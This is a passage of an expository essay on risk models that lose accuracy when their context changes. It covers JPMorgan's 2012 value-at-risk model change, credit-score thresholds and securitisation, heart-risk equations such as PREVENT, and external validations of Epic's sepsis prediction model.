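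More likely, the standard deviation was wrong. It reflected calmer markets, before many funds needed to sell the same shares at once. The RiskMetrics average would have adapted quickly. A fall of 25 standard deviations multiplies its variance by about 38 and its standard deviation by about 6, so an equal fall the next day would count as only four standard deviations. A measure that still showed 25 after several days must have used a much longer average, unless each day's fall was about six times the one before.

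### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. The office invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. Its staff in London made the trades, which the press attributed to the "London Whale" because they were large enough to move the market.

The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the bank as a whole had one of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the derivatives portfolio pushed both over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank instead of telling the traders to reduce their positions. The request they approved included a prediction that a new VaR model would soon lower the office's figure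 by 44%.

On 27 January, the first day the bank used the new model, it estimated value-at-risk at $66 million, half the old model's $132 million. On 6 April the new model gave $68 million and the old one $192 million. Meanwhile the portfolio had grown from a net $51 billion of derivatives at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March, but it never exceeded the office's value-at-risk limit after the change.

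Some of the reduction came from mistakes. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed the model, had never built a VaR model before. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that there was no money for a database for it. Hagan typed data into several spreadsheets by hand each day, often for hours. The bank's reviewers had called this process "error prone" and asked for it to be automated, but they approved the model anyway, and nobody checked whether the process was automated. The model also contained an unapproved component and errors in calculating default rates and correlations. According to the bank's investigation, one error probably halved the volatility and so lowered the VaR. The bank withdrew the model in May.

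These were plain errors. It is harder to say how much the bank wanted a lower number and how much it honestly believed the old one was too high.

The bank had reasonable arguments for the new model. It said that it had spent more than a year on the model, partly to meet new international rules. In a written description of the method, Hagan predicted that it would give *higher* figures. Hagan also pointed out that losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about one day in twenty, but the bank had had no such days in the previous year. If the old model had been correct and the days independent, the chance of this would have been about three in a million, so the old figures for the whole bank probably were too high. But the old model could have overestimated the risk of the whole bank without overestimating the risk of this portfolio, and a portfolio can lose little on ordinary days because its risk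 lies in the extreme ones, as the table above shows.

The emails suggest otherwise. In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent a plan for reducing the office's risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Model changes were to provide $7 billion of the proposed $13 billion reduction, including $500 million from VaR. During the breach in January, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the teams that reviewed models. Hagan felt rushed. The reviewers did little backtesting and did not run the two models side by side for the usual several months, and nobody asked why the figure had halved. Supervisors' guidance on model risk had called for independent review since April 2011.

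On the evidence, the change of VaR model looks more like a motivated choice than a deliberate deception. The traders thought the old model overstated their risk, and they pushed hard for one that would produce lower figures. They did not hide the expected reduction in VaR from senior managers, and the bank copied its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, into emails about it. The regulator asked no questions. Investors knew less, because in April the bank published a VaR figure without disclosing the change of model.

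The $95 million limit made sense only for the model in use when managers set it. Losing that assumption did at least as much damage as the motive for changing the model. Under the new model, the same holdings produced half the VaR, so the same limit allowed about twice the risk. Someone had recommended a new limit of $70 million, but the office was reviewing all its limits and did not change this one. Even an honest and accurate new model would have had the same effect. In the Subcommittee's view, the portfolio could not have tripled without the model change. That may be too strong, since Dimon said that a request to raise the bank's limit was normally a matter of "seconds", and the bank could have approved another increase.

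Both models shared a more basic assumption, that the holdings would stay fixed for a day and that past prices would show what might happen to them. This is reasonable if a bank can sell the next day at close to the current price, but this bank could not. In March Achilles Macris, one of the office's managers, wrote that if they had to reduce the portfolio, "we will not be able to defend our positions." Selling would push down the price of whatever they still held. Taleb had made a related point in 1997, that securities do not land in portfolios at random, so the fact that someone owns a security can be more informative than its price history. Scaling the old model's $192 million up to a year of 250 trading days by the square-root rule gives about $3 billion, half of what the bank lost.

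The Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in a highly stressed market, did much better. It rose from just under $2 billion at the start of January to $6.3 billion in late February. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's modelling group answered that the model had not changed, and that $33 billion of new positions explained the latest increase. The eventual loss came so close to $6.3 billion partly by luck, because credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm and the portfolio kept growing after February. Still, the episode counts against Taleb's rule that nothing truly harmful can be predictable, because the office had an estimate of a loss on this scale in February and disputed it.

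### Expected shortfall

Regulators have since moved towards expected shortfall. At the 99% level, this is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, while VaR is the loss at the edge of that 1%. In the table above, the 99% expected shortfall is $2.67 million for the normal distribution and $3.69 million for the fat-tailed one. Mina and Xiao already had a section on expected shortfall in 2001.

Expected shortfall corrects two faults in VaR. VaR ignores how bad the worst cases are, so a trader can lower it by moving losses further into the tail. It can also penalise diversification. Suppose a loan has a 0.8% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. With two such loans that default independently, the chance of at least one default is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $10 million. Expected shortfall at the same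 level, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, is $8 million for each loan and about $10.1 million for the pair, less than the $16 million total for the two loans measured separately.

The Basel Committee's new market-risk rules, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, use expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. For a normal distribution this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. For the fat-tailed distribution it is 2.82. Banks must also calibrate the measure to a period of severe stress and assume they need 10 to 120 days to exit a position, depending on its type.

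The revised measure still assumes that the next crisis will resemble a past one. The periods of 10 to 120 days improve on the assumption that everything can be sold in ten, but they are set by type of risk, and a bank that holds most of one market will need longer. Longer periods also require longer forecasts, and Jorion, in the *Journal of Risk*, cites Christoffersen and Diebold's finding that there is little evidence that anyone can predict volatility more than ten days ahead. An average of rare losses is also hard to estimate, because the worst 2.5% of a year of 250 trading days is about six days, and one of them can change the result considerably.

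An average of rare losses is also harder to check. Supervisors cannot backtest it by counting exceptions, so the new rules still use VaR for backtesting. The figure JPMorgan called VaR in 2012 was already an average of the worst days, but this did not help because the prices used to calculate it dated from before the bank had built up most of its position.

Adoption has been slow. Canada and Japan were applying the new rules by spring 2024. The European Union postponed its start to January 2027. Under plans Britain's regulator published in 2025, banks would begin with standard formulas in January 2027 and could use their own models under the new rules a year later. US regulators proposed a version in July 2023, met strong opposition from banks, and had not adopted it by the end of 2025. On those timetables, large banks in the EU, Britain and the United States will still be calculating their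 market-risk capital from VaR at the end of 2026.

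## Credit scores: assumptions about purpose

JPMorgan changed its model but kept the same limit. With consumer credit scores, the more common problem has been that people keep finding new uses for an old score. Lenders first used credit scores to decide who should get a loan. Later, lenders also used them to set the price of the loan, and investors used them to judge bundles of mortgages. Insurers, landlords and employers now consult credit records too, often to predict something other than whether a person will repay a debt.

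### From odds to points

To make a credit score, analysts take the records of many past borrowers, label each borrower good or bad by a fixed rule, and fit a model that estimates the odds that a new applicant will be good rather than bad. FICO, the dominant American score, ranks people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. This ranking is useful to a mortgage lender, but it doesn't measure the chance of losing money on a thirty-year loan.

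The analysts then convert the odds into points, so that a fixed number of points doubles them. Suppose that a score of 700 stands for odds of 40 to 1 and that every 20 points doubles the odds. (Real scores have their own scales.) Then

score = 700 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 40).

On this scale, anything that multiplies the odds by a given factor adds a fixed number of points. If owning a home doubles the odds, it is worth 20 points, whatever else is true of the applicant. This was convenient when lenders did the sums by hand. In *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, the sociologist Martha Poon describes the early commercial scorecards as plain sheets of cardboard, with points for the lender to add up.

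At 700, one borrower in 41 defaults, or 2.4%. If a recession halves everyone's odds, the same 700 means 20 to 1, or 4.8%.

| Score | Odds before | Default rate before | Default rate after odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 | 160 to 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 720 | 80 to 1 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 700 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 680 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 660 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 16.7% |

The ranking is unchanged, so the score separates good borrowers from bad as well as before, but it has lost its calibration. Something similar happened before the financial crisis. *Systemic risk in consumer finance*, Poon's essay in Limn, reproduces a Fair Isaac chart in which the share of bad borrowers at a given FICO score rose between 2005 and 2007. Fair Isaac attributed the rise to economic conditions.

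### From screening to pricing

A lender with 3,000 applicants and enough money for 1,000 loans needs only the ranking, like the hospital with one nurse. The recession will cost this lender money without changing who gets a loan.

A lender who sets prices by score needs to know the actual odds of repayment. If each default costs $10,000, then at 40 to 1 the lender must collect $250 from each borrower who repays to cover the one who doesn't. At 20 to 1 it must collect $500. A lender who keeps charging $250 at a score of 700 will lose money on average.

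For an investor in a pool of mortgages, the error can be much larger. An investor might hold 1,000 loans to borrowers with scores of 700 and lose money only if more than 40 of them default. At the original odds, and with independent defaults, the chance of a loss is about 0.1%. If the odds halve, it rises to about 85%. The recession also makes defaults less independent, because it affects all the borrowers at once.

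Poon (2009), in *From new deal institutions to capital markets*, traces how the FICO score came to be used for all three purposes through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and sell securities backed by them to investors. In the mid-1990s they built FICO scores into their automated underwriting, the software that decides which mortgages they buy. Lenders had traditionally controlled risk by turning people down. With a common number for every borrower, they could instead accept people with low scores and charge them more, and investors and rating agencies could describe a pool of such loans in the same terms. Poon calls this a move from control by screening to control by risk. *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring*, from the PricewaterhouseCoopers Endowment for The Business of Government, lists further uses, such as choosing how to collect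 from late payers and which loans to pool and sell to investors.

Poon argues that the shared score helped private investors build a subprime market without the two agencies. This plausibly explains how such a market became possible, but it can't show how much of the boom was due to the score rather than to cheap credit and rising house prices.

Lenders that share a score also affect one another's decisions. When some lenders cut their customers' credit limits during the crisis, the customers' scores fell because their balances were now a larger share of their limits. Other lenders then raised their charges. According to Limn, people who had never missed a payment could face higher monthly payments on several cards at once. Their scores had fallen because of a lender's decision, but other lenders treated the drop as information about the borrower.

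### The 620 cut-off

American mortgage lenders long treated applicants just above and just below a FICO score of 620 very differently, though the difference in risk is slight. On the invented scale, moving from 619 to 621 improves the odds by 7%.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used the credit score cutoff of 620 as a natural experiment in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb that made loans easier to sell if the borrower scored 620 or more. A lender could therefore expect to sell the loan of an applicant at 621, and had less reason to investigate that applicant than one at 619, whose loan it was more likely to have to keep. Since the borrowers were otherwise almost the same, a jump in defaults at 620 would have to come from something lenders did.

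The study examined securitised subprime loans, particularly low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income in full. About twice as many of these loans went to borrowers with scores just above 620 as to borrowers with scores just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. The effect appeared only where what Keys and colleagues called "soft information" mattered, which is what a lender learns by asking questions, such as whether the applicant's job is secure.

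An invented example shows how better scores can go with worse loans. Suppose 100 people with a score of 625 apply for mortgages, and 20 of them would default. A careful lender telephones employers and turns down 25 applicants, including 12 of the 20. Of the 75 loans this lender makes, 8 (11%) default. A lender who skips the calls makes all 100 loans, and 20% default. An investor sees 625 in both cases. The 11% depends on the lender's checks, just as the low predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma depends on the care they received.

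Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept the jump in defaults at 620 but explain it differently. Investigating an applicant costs money and is most worthwhile when the score is low, so a lender might sensibly investigate only below some cut-off, even for loans it means to keep. They argue that lenders took 620 from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, research the two agencies published in the 1990s associated about half of all defaults with scores below 620. That figure doesn't give the risk at 620, which also depends on how many borrowers scored below it. If lenders were following the guidelines, the jump in defaults is no evidence that securitisation made them careless. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample of loans that met the agencies' standards, lending and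 defaults both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders securitised did not.

According to an earlier paper by Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to the agencies, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then added loans that banks had kept. For low-documentation subprime loans, they found an effect through both the share that lenders sold and how quickly they sold them. Speed could matter even where the share did not jump, because a lender who sells a loan within weeks is unlikely to be holding it when the borrower stops paying.

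Both sides accept that lenders made more loans just above 620, checked them less carefully and saw more of them default. The claim that securitisation caused this is weaker than it first seemed, because guidelines alone could produce the same jump. The evidence for the claim is strongest in low-documentation subprime lending, where the two sides still disagree.

Either explanation is a problem for anyone who used the score to price a pool of loans. Lenders had begun to use a score of 620 to decide whether to investigate a loan, but the default rates associated with that score came partly from loans that someone had investigated. This is closer to Goodhart's law than the effect of a recession is, since the score would have been more reliable if lenders had not changed their behaviour because of it. Lenders could make it less reliable without manipulating anyone's score, by no longer checking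 things that the score left out and that investors never saw.

### Insurance, renting and hiring

In *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (2017), the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas applies the term "off-label" to the use of credit ratings outside lending, such as by insurers to set car premiums, landlords to choose tenants and employers to choose staff. The term comes from medicine, where off-label use means prescribing a drug for a condition the regulator has not approved it to treat. The drug may work very well for that condition, but the original trials do not show whether it does.

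The evidence is best for car insurance. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission found that insurance scores based on credit records predicted both how many claims drivers made and how much the claims cost, although it could not establish why. Insurers generally use scores weighted using insurance data rather than the ordinary credit score. This solves much of the problem, because analysts have fitted the weights to the new purpose and can test the scores against actual claims.

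Renting is closer to lending, since a landlord also wants to know whether someone will pay every month. But credit files often don't include rent payments, so a landlord may have to judge a tenant by their payments on credit cards and car loans.

Hiring is the weakest case. American employers usually receive a version of the credit report without the calibrated score, and they draw their own conclusions from its list of debts and late payments. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, a law review article, says that these reports do not seem to give employers any useful information. In 2010 an official of TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. The lack of research does not show that there is no link, but a company that sells the reports for this purpose might be expected to have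 studied the question.

Defenders of these uses have a reasonable case. Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2018) describes them all as having one purpose, to screen for behaviour that is costly to a business. If credit records do predict insurance claims, a ban on using them makes drivers with few claims pay for those with many. Employers who cannot see credit reports must also rely on other information, which may be worse. *Deleting a Signal*, by the economists Bartik and Nelson, found that state bans on employer credit checks made it harder for Black job seekers to find work, and that more of those hired soon lost their jobs. This suggests that employers had been learning something from the reports that they could not learn from an interview.

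Rona-Tas's objection applies even if the scores predict well. In the paper's abstract, it takes two forms. First, errors spread, so a mistake in a credit file that once lost someone a loan can now lose them a flat and a job as well. Second, scores help to bring about what they predict, which sociologists call performativity. Someone with a low score pays more for insurance, has less money left for debts, and misses a payment, which lowers the score again.

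*Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* describes some evidence for the second mechanism. The researchers used a rule change in March 2020 that altered the FICO scores of borrowers who were otherwise similarly risky, and found that a score one standard deviation higher cut defaults over the next year by 76%. This surprisingly large effect comes from a single online lending marketplace in the first year of the pandemic, so it may be much smaller elsewhere. Even a small effect would complicate the defence that scores predict default, because people whom a low score pushes into default count as correct predictions when analysts compare scores with outcomes.

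### New scores and old thresholds

For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only older versions of the FICO score, now known as Classic FICO. In April 2026 Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-04)* approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a competitor of FICO. Both newer models track how a borrower's balances change over time. VantageScore began in May with a pilot limited to 50 lenders. In September the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ordered them to accept it from every lender (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Lenders may use either Classic FICO or VantageScore, but must use the same one for every borrower on a loan. By October more than 20% of newly securitised mortgages had a VantageScore, according to company figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore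 captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

FICO 10T is approved but not yet in use at the two companies. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) gives a timetable that begins with pilot loans in December 2027. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for people with smaller deposits, will accept both new scores from January 2027.

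In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its automated underwriting, which now relies on its own analysis of risk factors, according to TENA Companies' *Fannie Mae Issues Selling Guide Announcement SEL-2025-09*. In April 2026 it still required at least 620, and often more, when a person did the underwriting. Lenders can also keep their own minimums, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

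Prices also depend on thresholds. Fannie Mae charges an upfront fee that varies with the score and with the size of the loan relative to the home's value. When Fannie Mae opened VantageScore to all lenders on 9 September, its *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) had a separate grid for the new score, with every band 20 points higher. On a $300,000 loan for 80% of a home's price, the fee was 0.875%, or $2,625, for a borrower with a Classic FICO score of 745, and 1.25%, or $3,750, for one with a VantageScore of 745. Fannie Mae did not treat the same number on the two scores as the same risk, even though both run from 300 to 850.

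This lasted three weeks. On 30 September Fannie Mae updated its letter to lenders to align the fees, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*, and Rodriguez reports that both scores now use the same grid. So the new score did inherit the old one's thresholds, or at least has to share them.

Fannie Mae could not have learned anything from new defaults in three weeks, though it may have re-examined older loans. VantageScore's makers say their model predicts better, but a better ranking wouldn't show that 745 means the same odds on both scales. The single grid can be defended as policy, because the regulator wanted more competition for FICO and the fees were never based purely on risk. Fannie Mae waives them for first-time buyers on modest incomes, for example. This defence justifies using one grid to set fees, but it doesn't help an investor who reads 745 as a measure of how likely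 a borrower is to default.

No single adjustment would suit every borrower. In a September interview that Once quotes, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of about 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On the September grids, the higher score would have saved such a borrower $1,500 on the same $300,000 loan. If the shared grid keeps the Classic FICO bands, the saving is $2,625. Other borrowers score lower on VantageScore. A loan originator with 23 years' experience gave those with long credit histories as an example.

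A lender who sees scores from two models can pick the higher one, which overstates borrowers' safety even if each model is accurate on average. Suppose that a borrower's risk corresponds to a score of 700, and that each model independently gives either 680 or 720 with equal probability. Each model averages 700, but the higher of the two scores is 720 three times out of four, so it averages 710, which is 10 points too high.

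Other users have been more careful to distinguish between the scores. Lenders must attach a code to every VantageScore loan they deliver so that Fannie Mae knows which model produced the score. In July, Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) introduced specific factors for how much mortgage insurers must hold against such loans. In June, bond investors and rating agencies were still drawing up temporary policies or comparisons with Classic FICO, according to Sinnock's *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (2026). Historical scores can help with such comparisons. In July, FICO 10T scores became public for loans that the two companies acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, so anyone setting a FICO 10T threshold can first check how often borrowers at that score defaulted.

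## Clinical risk calculators: assumptions about the population

A clinical risk calculator can mislead doctors even when they use it for its intended purpose, because their patients may differ from the people whose records were used to build it. Credit scores, by contrast, caused problems mostly when people found new uses for them.

### Fitting an equation to a cohort

In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors used them to decide who should consider a cholesterol-lowering statin. The data came from cohort studies, in which researchers measure people and follow them for years to see who falls ill. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports more than 24,000 participants. They were 40 to 79 years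 old and had no cardiovascular disease at the start. Many joined before 2000.

The analysts fitted a Cox model, which has two parts. One is a set of weights that turns a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and so on into a relative hazard. A relative hazard of 2 means that events happen to people like this at twice the average rate. The other part is the baseline survival, the share of average people who get through ten years without an event. Together they give

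ten-year risk = 1 − (baseline survival)^(relative hazard).

Suppose the ten-year baseline survival for an average person is 95%. A smoker with a relative hazard of 2 has a risk of 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. Twenty years later, fewer people smoke, treatment is better, and baseline survival has risen to 97.5%. A smoker with the same relative hazard now has a risk of 1 − 0.975², or just under 5%. The calculator still shows 10% because the 95% is a constant in its code. As with the invented score at the district hospital, its probabilities are about double what they should be, but it still ranks patients in the right order.

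The weights often carry over to new patients because high blood pressure damages arteries in much the same way everywhere. The baseline varies more because it reflects whatever the equation leaves out, such as diet and medical care. (The real equations have separate versions by sex and race. If the baseline fell in only one of these groups, the ranking between groups would suffer too.)

Researchers check whether a baseline has shifted through external validation, which means testing the equation on people whose data weren't used to build it. They use the unchanged equation to calculate each person's risk at the start, then compare the predictions with what happened. If the equation ranks people correctly by risk but gives the wrong probabilities, the correction can be as small as replacing a baseline value of 0.95 with 0.975. Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of the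 Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, cite growing evidence that heart-risk models often need this kind of local adjustment.

Testing a risk equation in a new population requires somebody to collect outcomes there. In the 1990s New Zealand's guidelines recommended an American equation from the Framingham Heart Study, although the country had no cohort on which to test it. In 2002 researchers gave general practitioners software that calculated a patient's risk and also enrolled the patient in a new cohort study, so using the equation produced the data for checking it.

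### How far the equations overestimated risk

Doubts about the Pooled Cohort Equations began almost as soon as they appeared. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Looks at CV Risk Scores For Multiethnic Population* (2015) describes a test of five scores on 4,227 people without diabetes, aged 50 to 74, from several ethnic groups. The Pooled Cohort Equations and three older scores from the Framingham study all overestimated risk.

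The results were more complicated in REGARDS, a cohort of adults from across the United States. Researchers followed 18,498 participants for up to five years. Among people who might be considering a statin, predicted ten-year risks below 7.5% were almost exactly right. Errors were larger at predicted risks of 10% or more, where the results depended on which participants the researchers included and how they identified events. The rates below are events per 1,000 people per year.

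| Participants with a predicted risk of 10% or more | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the analysis | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| Only people who might be deciding about a statin | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| The same, aged 65 or over, adding events from insurance claims | 16.4 | 17.4 |

The second row leaves out people with diabetes, with very high or low cholesterol, or already on statins, because the guideline did not use the score to decide about them. Judging by the third row, part of the apparent error came from missed events. REGARDS relied on participants or their relatives to report heart attacks and strokes, and in this older group about a quarter of events appeared only in claims to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. But claims can contain wrong diagnoses, so the 17.4 may be somewhat too high.

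Statin treatment is another possible explanation. According to The Hospitalist, roughly 40% of the REGARDS cohort began taking statins during the five years, which would have prevented some of the predicted events. But if statins cut risk by a quarter and 40% of people took them for the whole period, events would fall by only 10%. On those assumptions, the observed rate in the second row would have been about 13.3 without statins, still well below the predicted 15.1. Statins would explain more of the gap only if the people at highest risk were much more likely than others to start taking them, which is possible.

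A larger study found a much bigger error. It followed 307,591 adults without diabetes in one integrated health system for five years from 2008. Among people with a predicted five-year risk of 3.75% to 5%, only 0.9% had an event, less than a quarter of even the lower figure. Missed events are a less likely explanation here, because the researchers checked hospital databases and death certificates. The equations overestimated risk similarly for patients on statins. Yet the c statistic was 0.74, within the range of 0.71 to 0.82 the equations achieved in the original cohorts.

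According to *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort*, earlier research showed that statins, procedures to reopen arteries and better detection of events could not fully explain the overestimate. That seems right, but nobody can derive a single correction from these studies. People in one health system may be healthier than the country overall, and in the same decade the equations were nearly right for some Americans and four times too high for others.

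For some groups, the pooled cohort equations may even underestimate risk. *Performance of the pooled cohort equation in South Asians* followed 1,835 South Asian members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California for ten years. In the group with the lowest predicted risk, the equations predicted that 1.8% of people would have a cardiovascular event, and 4.9% did. Most of this gap came from people who took statins at some point, perhaps because some of them started only after a heart attack. Among those who never took statins, the predicted rate was 1.4% and the actual rate was 2.1%. Some members were in their thirties, below the minimum age for the equations.

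### Treating 40 people or 80

Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter. It lowers a ten-year risk of 10% to 7.5%, so 2.5 in every 100 patients avoid an event, and doctors must treat 40 people to prevent one. If the true risk is 5%, treatment lowers it to 3.75%, and doctors must treat 80 people to prevent one event.

Side effects do not become less common as a patient's risk falls. If the drug gives 2 in every 100 patients muscle pain, it causes 0.8 cases for each event it prevents in patients with a 10% risk, and 1.6 cases in patients with a 5% risk.

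The 2013 guideline generally recommended statins for patients with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%. At a risk of 7.5%, doctors treat 53 people to prevent one event. If the predictions are twice as high as they should be, a patient at the threshold has a true risk of 3.75%, and doctors must treat 107 such people for the same benefit. Patients with predictions between 7.5% and 15% then qualify for statins only because of the error, while those above 15% would qualify anyway.

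### PREVENT and the new thresholds

The American Heart Association introduced a successor, PREVENT, in 2023. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports that PREVENT's developers used 25 American datasets with 3.28 million people, added between 1992 and 2017, and tested the result on another 3.33 million people from 21 other datasets. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function and statin use. It estimates risk over both ten and thirty years, although the average follow-up was 4.8 years. The thirty-year figures must therefore come largely from combining shorter periods, which assumes that today's forty-year-olds will have the same risks at sixty as today's sixty-year-olds.

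In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, outside researchers Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that PREVENT had better discrimination and calibration than the old equations in a nationally representative sample. However, they tested ten-year predictions against deaths, and PREVENT also predicts nonfatal events. Its accuracy also still depends on the population. In *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, predicted risk was close to observed risk overall, but 6% too high for Japanese participants and 34% too high for Chinese participants.

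In March 2026 the two American heart organisations issued a new cholesterol guideline that replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) summarises the guideline. For people aged 30 to 79 with no known arterial disease and LDL cholesterol between 70 and 189 mg/dL, it recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and calls treatment reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. Doctors should also consider factors the equations omit, such as family history, and can order a scan for arterial calcium if they are still unsure.

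The lower thresholds are meant for use with PREVENT, which gives risks about 40% to 50% below those of the old equations, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). A threshold of 3% on PREVENT therefore makes about as many Americans eligible to consider a statin as 5% did before. JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model similarly lowered the bank's risk figures, but the bank kept its old limit. The guideline also supports the 3% threshold with trial evidence that does not depend on either calculator, which showed that the benefits of statins exceeded the harms for people with at least that risk.

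The new thresholds are safe only with the new equations. If a clinic's software still uses the old equations and its doctors have read that treatment starts at 5%, they would give statins to people with a PREVENT risk of 2.5% to 3%. The patient with a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 5% would now qualify for a statin at either figure, but the error would still affect the dose because the guideline recommends high-intensity treatment from 10%.

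### The Epic sepsis model

The Pooled Cohort Equations still ranked people fairly well, but a sepsis model installed in hundreds of American hospitals did not always do even that. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, whose record software is used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems, built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

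Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 (7%) of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (two-thirds). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to most of the flagged patients with sepsis anyway. The model caught 183 who did not get them in time, one for every 38 stays it flagged.

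Much of the discrepancy arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after sepsis had begun.

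The timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders them. The score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at one o'clock. This counts as a correct prediction 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 with only those from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before the first sign that doctors were investigating or treating sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because any model has less data early in a stay.

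This may also explain why the ranking did not carry over. A blood pressure reading means much the same in any hospital, but an order for antibiotics depends on how readily the doctors there prescribe them. The model therefore relied on assumptions about the staff as well as the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of this first version.

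Epic disputed the findings. In the statement Jercich reports, it said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that Epic also said the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed and that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy measurements.

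A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Changing the threshold cannot improve the AUC, because the AUC measures the ranking across every possible threshold. Tuning could do little to the equation, since the first version had fixed weights, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Access to the formula would have helped a hospital's analysts more than its nurses, but even the analysts could not have told from it how well the model would work on their own patients.

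Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and weights that each hospital can fit to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that it outperformed the first version at all four. For each system, the table gives the threshold at which the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

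| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

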